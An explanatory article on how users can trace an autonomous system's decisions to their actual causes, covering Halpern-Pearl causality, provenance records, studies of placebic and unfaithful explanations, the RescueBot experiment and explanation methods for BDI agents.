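# Traceability of Autonomous System Decisions: Inferring Causes from Explanations

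## What it means to trace a decision to its cause

Traceability is the extent to which the people who use an autonomous system can find the cause of its decisions, goals or beliefs. An autonomous system here is a robot or program that senses its surroundings, reasons about its observations and goals, and acts on the result. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) wrote this definition of traceability for people who work in teams with such systems, in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*. In their running example, a person and a robot look for victims after an earthquake, and the robot can give its reason for searching the kitchen.

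The paper belongs to goal-driven explainable AI, the study of agents that pursue goals and explain their actions to lay users. A related branch, data-driven explainable AI, tries to work out why a machine-learning model turns a given input into a given output. Tracing is easier in goal-driven agents because a programmer can build them with explicit goals and beliefs and read these out of memory. The definition can be extended to neural networks, but finding the cause is much harder there because they usually have no component labelled "belief".

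### From percept to decision

A decision comes late in a chain of causes. A percept is information that reaches the system through its sensors or inputs, such as a heat reading. A belief is something the system represents as true about the world, whether or not it is true, such as that someone is lying under a beam. A goal is a state of affairs the system acts to bring about, such as having every victim outside. Percepts give rise to beliefs, beliefs and goals together produce a decision, and the resulting action changes what the sensors pick up next.

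Verhagen and colleagues illustrate the links with statements from an imaginary rescue robot. The robot is carrying a victim named Tom to the emergency zone (an action) because he is badly injured (a percept). It will save all children first (a goal) because they are the most vulnerable (a norm). The chain can run back past the machine to whoever programmed it, as with this norm. The paper distinguishes "functional" elements (goals, knowledge, beliefs, decisions and actions) from "outward" ones, such as design choices and the reasons for building the system. Traceability covers only the functional elements. A user who traces the goal back to the norm has found the kind of cause that traceability requires, even without knowing who chose the norm.

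The definition sets no limit on how far back a user must trace a decision. The paper gives a belief as the cause of a decision in one illustration and a sensor detection in another. Both can be true, since the detection caused the belief. But if the sensor was faulty, a user who stops at the belief will miss the part that needs repair.

The robot can also make its statements about Tom and the children without the "because". Telling a teammate "I am carrying victim Tom to the emergency zone" is disclosure, which means saying what the system believes, wants or does, but not why. (The 2021 paper calls this transparency, but disclosure is a safer name because transparency has so many other meanings.) Adding that Tom is badly injured turns the statement into an explanation, which links a decision, goal or belief to a reason or cause. With disclosure alone, the user has to guess the link. A teammate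 who hears only that the robot will save children first might reasonably conclude that it believes the area holds many children and few adults. That guess would be wrong if the goal comes from a norm about vulnerability.

The paper predicts that disclosure alone lets people overrule or redirect a system, but that they need explanations before they can trace its decisions. It leaves both predictions to later experiments and suggests a possible measure, which is to freeze a simulated mission at random moments and ask users how far they agree with "I feel like I can find the cause of the system's decision". This item fits the definition awkwardly because it records users' feeling that they can find the cause, not their ability to find it, so a smooth but false explanation could earn a high score.

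The paper acknowledges a related limit. It considers only users whose understanding matches the system, and leaves aside those who wrongly believe they understand it. Verhagen's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reprints the definition unchanged. Anyone who applies it therefore still needs a way to tell a cause the user has found from one the user has only imagined, and that depends on what "cause" means.

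### What counts as a cause

Tracing a decision means searching for its actual cause, which is what brought about that particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) introduces this notion with an example similar to "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year," which concerns one event, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. One kind of claim can be true without the other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) mentions a cigarette that starts a house fire, although people smoke all the time without burning their houses down. Knowing that a robot generally heads for rooms where it detects people helps predict its behavior, but does not establish that a detection sent it into this room today.

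The everyday way to find an actual cause is the but-for test. In Anglo-American courts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a defendant's action was a cause of the harm if the victim would not have suffered it but for that action. Engineers can apply the same idea to a machine with a counterfactual test, in which they change the supposed cause, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. If they have the program and its inputs, they can often run the alternative course of events, whereas a judge has to imagine it.

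Now take two smoke detectors, A and B, that feed one sprinkler. A signal from either detector is enough to open the valve. There is a fire, both detectors go off, and the sprinkler starts. Write A = 1 for "detector A signals", B = 1 for "detector B signals" and S = 1 for "the sprinkler runs". The wiring is then a one-line equation:

S = A or B

If detector A had been 0 and B had stayed at 1, the sprinkler would still have run (S = 1), so A was not a cause under the but-for test. The same reasoning rules out B, which leaves the sprinkler's start with no apparent cause.

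When two culpable people each do something sufficient to cause a harm, neither act is necessary for it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold both people liable in such cases.

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a repair that has become a standard reference point. They describe a situation with variables and equations, as in the sprinkler example, and let the tester change other facts before applying the but-for test. In plain words, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it once certain other things have changed, provided that those changes do not interfere with the process by which the event produced the outcome. Slightly simplified, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if three conditions hold:

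1. X = x and Y = y both actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, W, and some values for them, w′, such that (a) with W at w′, changing X to another value makes Y differ from y; and (b) with X left at x, Y stays at y, even if only some of W moves to w′ and any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous.

The last condition is there for tidiness. Without it, lighting a match and sneezing would count as the cause of a fire.

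For the sprinkler, let X be detector A and let W contain only detector B. If B is disconnected, so that B = 0, the sprinkler stays off without a signal from A, which satisfies part (a). With a signal from A, it runs whether B stays disconnected or returns to its actual value, which satisfies part (b). So A = 1 is an actual cause of S = 1, and the same argument with A and B swapped shows that B = 1 is also an actual cause.

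Ten years after the journal version of that paper, Halpern published a stricter, modified definition, under which the tester may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Detector B did signal, so B has to stay at 1 or change as part of the suspected cause. Changing A alone therefore no longer stops the sprinkler. Changing A and B together does, so the cause is the pair, and each signal is part of a cause. Halpern counts as an advantage that this version distinguishes wiring in which either detector can open the valve from wiring in which the valve needs both signals. When the valve needs both, each signal passes the plain but-for test and is a cause by itself.

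For someone who only wants to know why the floor is wet, the old and new versions differ mostly in phrasing, since both point to both detectors. The difference matters more to someone designing a test. Anyone who switches off suspected causes one at a time will rule out both detectors and look for a third cause that does not exist.

A small change to the wiring makes the cause harder to trace. Suppose the control panel responds to detector A and locks B out once A has opened the valve. Two more variables describe this: P = 1 if A's signal opens the valve, and Q = 1 if B's signal does.

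P = A  
Q = B and not P  
S = P or Q

Both detectors signal again, so P = 1, Q = 0 and S = 1. A still fails the but-for test, because without A the panel would have acted on B's signal. Yet A plainly opened the valve, and B had no effect. Halpern's modified definition correctly counts A as a cause, because if Q is held at its actual value of 0 and A is set to 0, the sprinkler stays off. Holding variables at their actual values doesn't make B a cause, because P already keeps the valve open. Cases like this, where a backup was available but never used, are called preemption. The literature usually illustrates preemption with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's arriving first. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) grants that holding variables fixed seems ad hoc at first, but defends the method because it has wider uses. By fixing everything off one causal path,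 an analyst can isolate the influence that travelled along that path.

Nobody could tell the lockout panel from the simple one on the day of the fire using only A, B and S. Halpern and Pearl stress that every verdict is relative to a model, and that two closely related models can disagree about whether one event caused another. They regard this as a virtue because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. Halpern shows that adding variables to the either-detector model for "A alone opened the valve", "B alone did" and "both did" changes each signal from part of a cause to a cause on its own. Somebody has to choose the variables, and for a machine the choice depends heavily on what its builders decided to record.

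The definition of a cause is not settled either. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts his modified definition and lists several later revisions, including one that defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of conditions that are sufficient together. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) counts seven definitions by the philosophers Andreas and Günther and argues that some of them are equivalent.

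Most of this need not worry someone tracing a robot's decision. Halpern proves that his version and the two before it agree whenever a single event passes the but-for test, and *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) likewise treats passing as arguably sufficient for being a cause, though not necessary. So a supposed cause that passes the test has good support, but one that fails can't be ruled out until someone has checked for a backup that would have produced the same decision.

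### Logs, provenance and faithful explanations

People who want to trace a decision usually start with whatever the system stored or displayed, and they can easily mistake one kind of material for another.

A log is a time-stamped record of events, kept whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. The sprinkler's log might show signals from detectors A and B at 14:02:07 and an open valve at 14:02:08. Even if every entry is correct, the log doesn't establish what caused the valve to open, because it fits all three wirings: either signal is enough, the valve needs both, or A locks B out.

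Provenance is a record of which data, processes and people an output was derived from. The sprinkler's provenance record would link the command to open the valve to the control panel, and the panel to the two signals it read. This looks much more like a causal account, and designers of provenance systems have often presented it as one. Cheney (2010) tested this idea against Halpern and Pearl's definition in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*. He found that following the links backwards from a result reaches all its actual causes, but may also include things that made no difference. For example, the lockout panel read B's signal, so B is in the record even though it had no effect on the valve.

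Cheney also argues from computational complexity that following links cannot in general identify the actual causes. Following links is fast, but deciding whether something is an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

Cheney considers two extremes in how much to record. One is to store the program with its inputs, so that anyone can rerun it and vary the inputs. This is valuable for testing, but he calls it "nearly useless as an explanation" for users who are not programmers. The other is to record everything, and he asks whether that includes what the programmer had for breakfast.

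Cheney's more helpful suggestion is a standard for what a reader should be able to work out from a record. Suppose a program computes Y = X + 1 and then Z = Y × 2, and that X is 3. A record stating that Y was 4 and Z was 8 is accurate, but a reader can't use it to work out what Z would have been if someone had forced Y to be 5. If the record also includes the two rules, the reader can work out that Z would have been 10. Cheney calls the second kind of record a local approximation. It need not predict how the program behaves on other inputs, but it does predict how this run would have changed if someone had altered its intermediate steps. A counterfactual test of a past decision needs a record with about this much information.

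A faithful explanation names what produced the decision. For the lockout panel, it would be that the valve opened because detector A sensed smoke. An inspector who relied on the records could approve the false explanation that the valve opened because detector B sensed smoke, since the log shows that B did sense smoke and the provenance record connects B to the valve. To catch the error, the inspector would have to remove A's signal while keeping B locked out, as it was during the fire, and observe that the valve stays shut.

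### Other meanings of the word

Software engineers have long used "traceability" in a different sense, for the links between a requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In manufacturing and the food trade, it means the recorded history of goods, which lets a shop trace a bad batch back to the farm. The European Union's expert group on AI and the computer scientist Joshua Kroll each use the word in their own way, tied to documentation and accountability. Verhagen's dissertation also uses it in a second sense when discussing meaningful human control, which aims to trace an agent's behaviour back to people who understand it and can answer for it. A sprinkler panel could satisfy all of these senses, with complete paperwork and a named engineer, and its owner might still not know which detector opened the valve.

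### Four questions for any case

To judge whether someone can trace a particular decision in the 2021 sense, one needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the system record? This includes what it left out, since a missing variable can make two different causes look alike.
2. What explanation did the user get? It may cite a percept, a belief, a goal or a norm, or amount to no more than disclosure.
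3. Which cause could a person infer from that explanation, with or without the records?
4. What test would show the inference to be wrong? If there is none, the user has been given a reason to believe something about the machine and no way of finding out whether it is true.

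## A rescue robot that says why it is searching the kitchen

In an example from Verhagen and colleagues, a robot and its human teammate are searching a collapsed house. If the robot says only that they should search the kitchen, the teammate may guess that it has detected something urgent there. If it adds "because my sensors show the presence of two trapped people", the teammate is supposed to infer that the detection caused the decision.

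The announcement alone lets the teammate overrule the robot and pick the basement instead, or accept the decision and send the robot in first to check that the room is safe. According to the paper, the teammate needs the explanation as well to trace the decision, contest it ("But what about the trapped baby in the basement?"), predict that the robot will go wherever it detects people, and verify its reasoning.

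Contesting and predicting may need less than that. Anyone who knows about the baby can object to searching the kitchen without hearing the robot's reason, and someone who has watched the robot enter a dozen rooms may well guess the next one. Verhagen and colleagues use "verifying" in the weak sense of checking that the reasoning makes sense and sounds valid, and they expressly exclude formal checks of the program. A teammate can therefore verify an explanation in this sense and still be wrong about the cause.

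### What the teammate has to assume

The robot claims that it has chosen the kitchen, that its sensors show two people, and that the sensor reading led to the choice. The teammate can see the robot set off and could perhaps check the sensor display, but has to trust the robot that the reading led to the choice.

In the paper's illustration, the teammate also infers that two people are stuck in the kitchen and thinks of going there to help, although the robot's explanation does not state that anyone is there. If the sensor has mistaken a warm oven for a person, the explanation still gives the correct reason for the robot's decision, but the teammate is mistaken about who is in the kitchen.

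To accept the causal link, the teammate has to assume that the message gives the robot's real reason. Software can choose a destination with one routine and write the message with another, which selects any fact that makes the destination sound sensible. The teammate also has to assume that the robot used the detection, since it might have stored the reading and then picked the kitchen for another reason. To conclude that the robot would have stayed out of the kitchen without the detection, the teammate has to assume that no other cause was enough by itself.

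The 2021 paper happens to supply a rival cause. In a list of sample messages, the robot is going to search the kitchen "because nobody did yet". Both reasons could hold at once. Write D = 1 for "the sensors show people in the kitchen", U = 1 for "nobody has searched the kitchen" and K = 1 for "the robot searches the kitchen". If D and U are both 1, at least four simple rules send the robot in, and it could send the same message about its sensors under each of them. Two counterfactual tests tell the rules apart:

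| Rule | Nobody detected, kitchen unsearched | People detected, kitchen already searched |
|---|---|---|
| K = D | stays out | searches |
| K = D and U | stays out | stays out |
| K = D or U | searches | searches |
| K = U | searches | stays out |

If the rule is K = U, the explanation is false, because the robot never used the detection. If the rule is K = D or U, the explanation leaves out a cause that was enough by itself, and a teammate who thinks the robot only goes where it detects people will be surprised when it next enters an empty room. Distinguishing these two rules requires the test in which the robot detects people in a kitchen that someone has already searched, because if the detection is removed instead, the robot searches the kitchen under both rules.

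Nobody can run such tests in a collapsed house, but engineers who have the program could run them in simulation. The robot in the 2021 paper is imaginary and has no program or log, so its teammate's inference only illustrates how tracing would work if all the assumptions held.

### What listeners read into "because"

People usually infer more from an explanation than it states. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) gives the example of a flatmate who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and who is good at only one of them. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, a listener will probably infer that anatomy was her weak subject.

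They argue that this works because speakers choose between causes in a regular way and listeners use the pattern. Speakers tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed both of two causes, and more often cite the usual one when either was enough. A listener can reason backwards from the choice if the speaker is cooperative, knows what happened and uses "because" in the normal way.

Kirfel and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with animated clips. Some participants watched billiard balls roll through two blockers. One blocker let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Other participants watched two employees enter an office with a motion detector, one of them against the boss's orders. Both causes always occurred. Participants first chose an explanation themselves, then read one chosen by a fictional participant called Ben and judged what he had seen.

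In the first experiment, 154 participants knew whether the outcome needed both causes, and judged whether Ben had cited the unusual one. On a scale from 0 (certainly the usual cause) to 100 (certainly the unusual one), they averaged 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either was enough. In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was unusual, and judged from Ben's explanation whether the outcome needed both. On a scale where 100 meant certainly both, they averaged 74 when Ben cited the unusual cause and 27 when he cited the usual one.

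Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives almost the same answer. When participants chose their own explanations in the second experiment, 87% cited the unusual cause if both were necessary, and 33% did so if either was enough. If the two wirings are equally likely beforehand, then

P(both needed, given that the speaker cites the unusual cause) = (0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

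In the collapsed house, detections are presumably rare and unsearched rooms common. A teammate who hears the robot cite a detection will therefore lean towards the rule K = D and U, as they would if a person had said it. But suppose the programmer made the robot mention a detection whenever it has one. It would then give this message under either rule, so 0.87 and 0.33 both become 1, and the probability of K = D and U stays at 0.5, the teammate's starting point. The teammate's inference is then unsupported, but they can't tell this from the message.

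Kirfel and colleagues make a similar point about human speakers, that a listener who knew someone always cites unusual events could learn nothing about the wiring from that person's choice. Their participants seem to have interpreted Ben by considering what they would have said themselves, since the inference was strongest among those whose own choices followed the usual pattern. This approach is sensible with a stranger but works poorly for a message template.

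Researchers have not settled why speakers follow the pattern. One proposal is that speakers point to the cause most worth changing. When both balls have to get through, guaranteeing the unlikely ball raises the chance of the outcome from 0 to 0.8, while guaranteeing the likely ball raises it only to 0.2. When either ball is enough, the likely one makes the bigger difference. But the factor most worth changing in future may not have caused the outcome in this case. For example, Kirfel and colleagues mention a patient who takes an effective treatment but recovers independently of it.

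These experiments show how people interpret a truthful speaker once they understand the set-up, because the researchers excluded recruits who failed checks on comprehension and attention (27% in one experiment and 33% in the other). They don't show whether people would notice a false explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) develops the approach formally, starting from the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The kitchen message doesn't answer the most obvious such question, whether the robot would have searched the room anyway.

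### Explanations that explain nothing

A "because" can satisfy people even when no reason follows it. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the copying job was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain the need to go first, 93% agreed.

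Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw fuller explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

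Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well they felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results. The median was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebo explanations and 4 with the fuller ones. Median trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. The four in the placebo group said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes.

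Eiband and colleagues used a mock-up app that simulated personal recommendations, so even the fuller, "real" explanations described calculations that had not produced the salad recommendation. People who read these explanations felt that they understood the algorithm, although the researchers had never built one.

The rating of felt understanding closely resembles the questionnaire item Verhagen and colleagues suggest for traceability, so a placebo could presumably raise the traceability score too.

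Eiband and colleagues had only ten people per group and did not test their results statistically. All the participants were German and had a background in IT, and a poor choice of lunch had no real consequences for them. Later findings are mixed. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 162 people used an unreliable system for a task that is hard to judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the system's predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people decide whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions, and fewer of them followed the AI when it came with plausible but unfaithful explanations. Perhaps people resist a bad explanation more easily when they already have an opinion, as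 many do about Eurovision songs.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both placebo explanations and no explanation. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether an effect comes from the content of an explanation or from its mere presence.

### The RescueBot experiment

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, who devised the kitchen example, later tested disclosure and explanation on people. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), they paired each of 72 participants with a simulated robot called RescueBot. The study is also the third chapter of Verhagen's dissertation.

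Each pair had ten minutes to find eight injured victims among 28 figures across nine areas of a two-dimensional map and deliver them in a set order. Every participant did this twice. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate drop zone. In the high-interdependence version, they shared one drop zone, and RescueBot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell certain children apart.

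The researchers gave RescueBot four communication styles and assigned each participant to one. The silent version sent messages only to ask for help when it needed it. The disclosing version also reported what it was doing and what it had found, for example that it was moving to a certain area. The explaining version added reasons, for example that this area was the closest one not yet searched. The adaptive version gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained. All four versions followed the same rules for moving and rescuing.

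At the end, participants rated how well they understood RescueBot. The researchers also froze each task twice and asked eight factual questions about the robot.

| Style | Felt understanding (mean rank) | Correct answers, low interdependence | Correct answers, high interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 32.7 | 18% | 56% |
| Disclosing | 73.8 | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 89.7 | 44% | 69% |
| Explaining | 93.7 | 47% | 71% |

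A mean rank is a group's average position when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, so a higher number means people felt they understood more. All three communicating versions scored significantly higher than the silent one. The explaining version ranked above the disclosing one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Verhagen and colleagues report no evidence that adding explanations to disclosure improved understanding. With about 18 people per style, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

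The analysis also appears to have counted every score twice. The four mean ranks average 72.5, the midpoint of 144 ranked scores, but the 72 participants filled in this questionnaire only once. Double counting would make differences between the styles look more certain than they were. Even so, the difference between explanation and disclosure was not significant. The gap between silence and the other styles is large enough to remain significant after a correction.

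The factual questions give explanation slightly more support. When interdependence was low, participants with the silent robot did about as well as someone guessing among five options, and all three other groups did significantly better. When interdependence was high, only the group with the explaining robot significantly outscored the silent group, but this does not establish that explanation beat disclosure.

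Neither measure captures traceability. The factual questions covered where RescueBot was, which areas it had searched, which victims it had found, what it was doing and which victims it could not carry, but not why it made its decisions. The 2021 paper had suggested a "why" question ("Why is the agent going to search in the kitchen?"), but the experiment did not include it. A participant could therefore answer every question correctly without knowing the cause of any decision. The other measure, the understanding questionnaire, recorded people's impressions.

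Explanations seemed to affect what participants did. They left RescueBot to carry more of the victims they had found when it explained itself than when it was silent, and more with the adaptive version than with the disclosing one. There was no placebo version, so it is unclear whether the reasons themselves made the difference.

RescueBot is a better subject for tracing than the imaginary robot because its rules are known. When it did not know where the next victim was, it went to the closest unsearched area, and the explaining version gave that as its reason. This explanation is faithful to the rule. But if the participant had announced a plan to search that area, RescueBot went to the next closest one, and none of its fourteen message templates mentions the announcement as a reason. A participant who relied on the message would attribute the choice to distance, even though their own announcement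 had changed it. RescueBot stored these announcements, so an engineer could replay the decision without the announcement and see whether the robot picked the nearer area.

RescueBot could not have sent the kitchen message, because it detected victims only from one grid cell away and had to enter a room to sense anyone inside. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that its short reasons may have added too little information to make a large difference. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what the robot would have done in other circumstances, come closest to what a teammate needs for tracing, but the researchers had ruled them out because they would have made the messages much longer.

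### Measuring whether people find the cause

In the nearest later study, *How Do Users Experience Traceability of AI Systems?* (Schrills and Franke, 2023), 80 people observed a simulated system that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The system disclosed varying amounts of information about its calculations, and participants tried to predict its results over more than 60 rounds. The study uses "traceability" in a different sense, to mean users' experience of following the system's information processing, which the researchers measured with a rating scale. According to *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, by Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, the scale covers how far people feel able to perceive, understand and predict what a system does with information.

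Schrills and Franke conclude that a high level of disclosure may open a gap between these ratings and people's skill at predicting the system. They suggest that designers use prediction tasks to realign the two. This supports the worry about asking users how well they can trace a decision, and a prediction test is certainly harder to pass just by feeling well informed. But correct predictions don't show that a user has identified the cause either, because someone who expects the robot to enter every unsearched room where it detects people will be right under all four kitchen rules.

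Verhagen later measures traceability in the dissertation, but in the sense tied to meaningful human control. No later experiment seems to have tested whether a robot's teammates can find the actual cause of its decisions.

Researchers could adapt the RescueBot set-up to do so by giving the robot a longer sensor range and one of the four kitchen rules, chosen at random for each participant. Some participants would receive reasons that reflect the rule, some disclosure alone, and some a placebo. After the robot entered the kitchen, the researchers would ask participants whether it would have gone in if its sensors had shown nobody there, and whether it would have gone in if someone had already searched the room. Simulated reruns would supply the correct answers, and a participant who got both right would have identified the rule that sent the robot in.

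## A coffee-fetching agent that answers why-questions from its record

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps its beliefs, goals and plans as separate items in memory, where other software can read them. A desire is a goal the agent has, and an intention is a goal it is pursuing, usually together with the plan it has picked. The programmer writes the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger (often a new goal), a condition the agent must believe before it can use the plan, and a list of steps. The agent repeatedly takes in percepts, updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose condition holds and carries out a step.

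The kitchen-searching robot's teammate had to trust that the robot's message gave the real reason. A BDI agent's answer should require less trust, because a program can assemble it from the same beliefs, goals and plans that the agent used to choose its actions.

### Three ways to get coffee

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, models a visiting academic called Jo as a BDI agent looking for coffee. Jo's options form a goal tree, which breaks the top goal of getting coffee into smaller goals and finally into actions. The top goal has three branches. Jo needs to complete only one branch, but must do all of its steps in order.

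| Branch | Condition | Steps | Coffee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | a staff card is available | get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | bad | none |
| Office | Ann, a colleague, is in her office | go to the office, take a pod, get coffee | good | none |
| Shop | Jo has money | go to the shop, pay, get coffee | very good | high |

The first kitchen step splits again because Jo can use a personal card or borrow a colleague's. Each branch also has a distance from Jo's starting point.

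The last two columns let Jo rank the branches. Winikoff and colleagues base this ranking on the work of the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their own actions with beliefs, desires and "valuings". A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. In the agent, a valuing is a preference for one branch over another.

An execution trace is a time-ordered record of an agent's percepts, beliefs, goals, choices and actions. Suppose Jo's trace contains these entries:

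1. Goal: get coffee.
2. Beliefs: a staff card is available, Ann is not in her office, Jo has money.
3. Choice: the shop branch.
4. Action: go to the shop.
5. Action: pay.
6. Action: get coffee.

Someone now asks, "Why did you go to the shop?" The explanation function uses the goal tree and the trace to collect reasons as follows.

- **The action itself.** If Jo never went to the shop, the question makes no sense and the function returns a special marker. Otherwise it collects the action's preconditions. Going to the shop has none, whereas paying would require money.
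- **The choice above the action.** The function collects the condition of the branch Jo took (Jo had money) and the failed condition of any branch that was closed (Ann was not in her office). For each branch that was open but not taken, it adds a preference (Jo prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee).
- **Goals.** It adds the goal of getting shop coffee. It leaves out the top goal, because "get coffee" is less informative than "get shop coffee".
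- **Links to later steps.** Jo had to be at the shop in order to get coffee there.

A second program turns these reasons into English. It can also explain why one branch ranked higher, for example because the shop has the best coffee and quality matters most.

The function must use the beliefs Jo held when choosing. If Ann has since returned, checking her office now would produce a false answer. The trace also records failed attempts. If Ann leaves for a meeting while Jo is on the way to her office, Jo goes to the shop instead, and the answer includes the failed attempt to get pod coffee. Without a record of that attempt, nobody could tell this trip from one in which Jo chose the shop at the start.

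### Which of the reasons made a difference

Because the goal tree is a program, an engineer can change one belief, rerun the choice and see where Jo goes. The result depends on how Jo ranks the branches. In the original story, Jo's first priority is real coffee and the second is saving money, so Jo prefers Ann's free coffee to the shop's. Another agent might simply want the best coffee available.

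| Change | Real coffee first, then low cost | Best coffee first |
|---|---|---|
| Jo has no money | kitchen | kitchen |
| Ann is in her office | office | shop |
| No staff card is available | shop | shop |

Money passes the counterfactual test under both rankings. Ann's absence passes only under the first, because an agent that wants the best coffee would have gone to the shop even if Ann had been at her desk.

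Yet both agents give the same reasons: they had money, Ann was out and they prefer shop coffee to kitchen coffee. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives formal rules that include the failed condition of every closed branch without checking whether the agent would have taken that branch. A listener could easily conclude, wrongly, that Jo would have gone to Ann's office if Ann had been in.

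Cheney found the same weakness in provenance records. The remedy here seems simple. The program could mention a closed branch only if the agent ranks it above the branch it took. The goal tree and the trace together also meet Cheney's standard for a useful record, because a reader can work out from them how the run would have gone under different conditions.

### Following a trace backwards

Jo has a small goal tree and pursues one goal at a time, but real agents often pursue several at once. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, describes a system for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. The system adapts a debugging method that stores each change in an agent's beliefs and goals instead of saving the whole state every time. A programmer can use these changes to reconstruct the agent's state at any earlier step. Koeman and colleagues extended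 the method to also store events such as the agent selecting a plan or creating an intention.

To answer a question about an action, the system works back through these events:

1. The agent performed the action because it had selected a plan containing it.
2. It selected the plan because it believed the plan's condition and because some event, such as a new goal or belief, had triggered it.
3. That event came from an earlier plan, from a percept or from the start of the program.

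Two linked events may be far apart in the trace, with steps from other tasks in between. Each intention therefore has a number, which stops the system from explaining one task with an event from another. By default, the user sees only why the agent selected the plan or created the intention, and can click for more. In one example, a user who asks why a robot lifted some rubble can then ask why it held a belief about location. A dictionary written for each application translates the program's symbols into ordinary phrases.

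If two Gwendolen plans could both have made the robot lift the rubble, the trace shows which one the robot selected, whereas the sprinkler log could not show which detector had opened the valve.

However, the answer doesn't mention that the other plan was available as a backup. The trace lists the plans that were applicable at each choice, but the rules for answering why-questions leave out the plans the agent passed over and how it chose between them. By default, Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. A user who is told only that the plan's condition held won't learn that reordering the plans in the code could have changed the action.

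Koeman and colleagues tried the system on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. In informal feedback, the program's developers said the explanations would be useful to their expert users. The prototype did not answer why-not questions.

### Finding where two accounts part

People often ask why an agent did something because they expected it to do something else. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) uses that expectation by giving each side in a conversation its own version of the execution trace. The two sides question each other until they find a disagreement that accounts for the difference.

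In the main example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second location and drill for a sample, but it stops at the waypoint. The human asks why it did not make the second move at step 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The human names a plan with three conditions: the rover is at the waypoint, it has the goal of reaching the location, and the terrain is safe. The rover accepts the first two. The human believes that the terrain was safe from step 6 until at least step 16, but the rover has believed otherwise since step 15. When the human asks why, the rover answers that it perceived the change.

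Here the human has inferred something specific about the robot's state, and the conversation shows which part of the inference was wrong. A one-way explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention the terrain.

In another example, a robot inspects some barrels when the human expected it to inspect a wall. Both plans are applicable. The human thinks the wall has priority, but the robot's program ranks the two equally. Dennis and Oren's language picks at random between equally ranked plans, so no belief or goal explains why the robot chose the barrels.

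Dennis and Oren prove that a reply is always available and that every conversation ends. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some conversation will trace the dispute to a plan that one side lacks, a difference in priorities or a percept. This may not be the earliest point where the traces diverge. The questions work backwards from one action, and a side with several things to challenge picks one at random. If the human has missed two percepts, a single conversation may reveal only one of them.

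The proofs assume that both sides reason correctly from their beliefs and plans, which people often fail to do. In the implementation, a second software agent played the human. Dennis and Oren chose printed examples that made intuitive sense from a large number of generated conversations. Many of the others contained digressions that would seem redundant to a person. They have not shown that a human user can find the right cause through such a conversation.

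### Explanations for different readers

A complete trace helps programmers but is tedious for nearly everyone else. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini et al., 2026) divides explanations into three levels. The implementation level, for developers, follows the steps of the programming language. The design level, for software designers, describes beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level, for users, covers only what the system is supposed to do for them. For Jo, the three explanations might be that the interpreter selected a certain plan, that Jo formed an intention to get shop coffee, and that the visitor went out for coffee.

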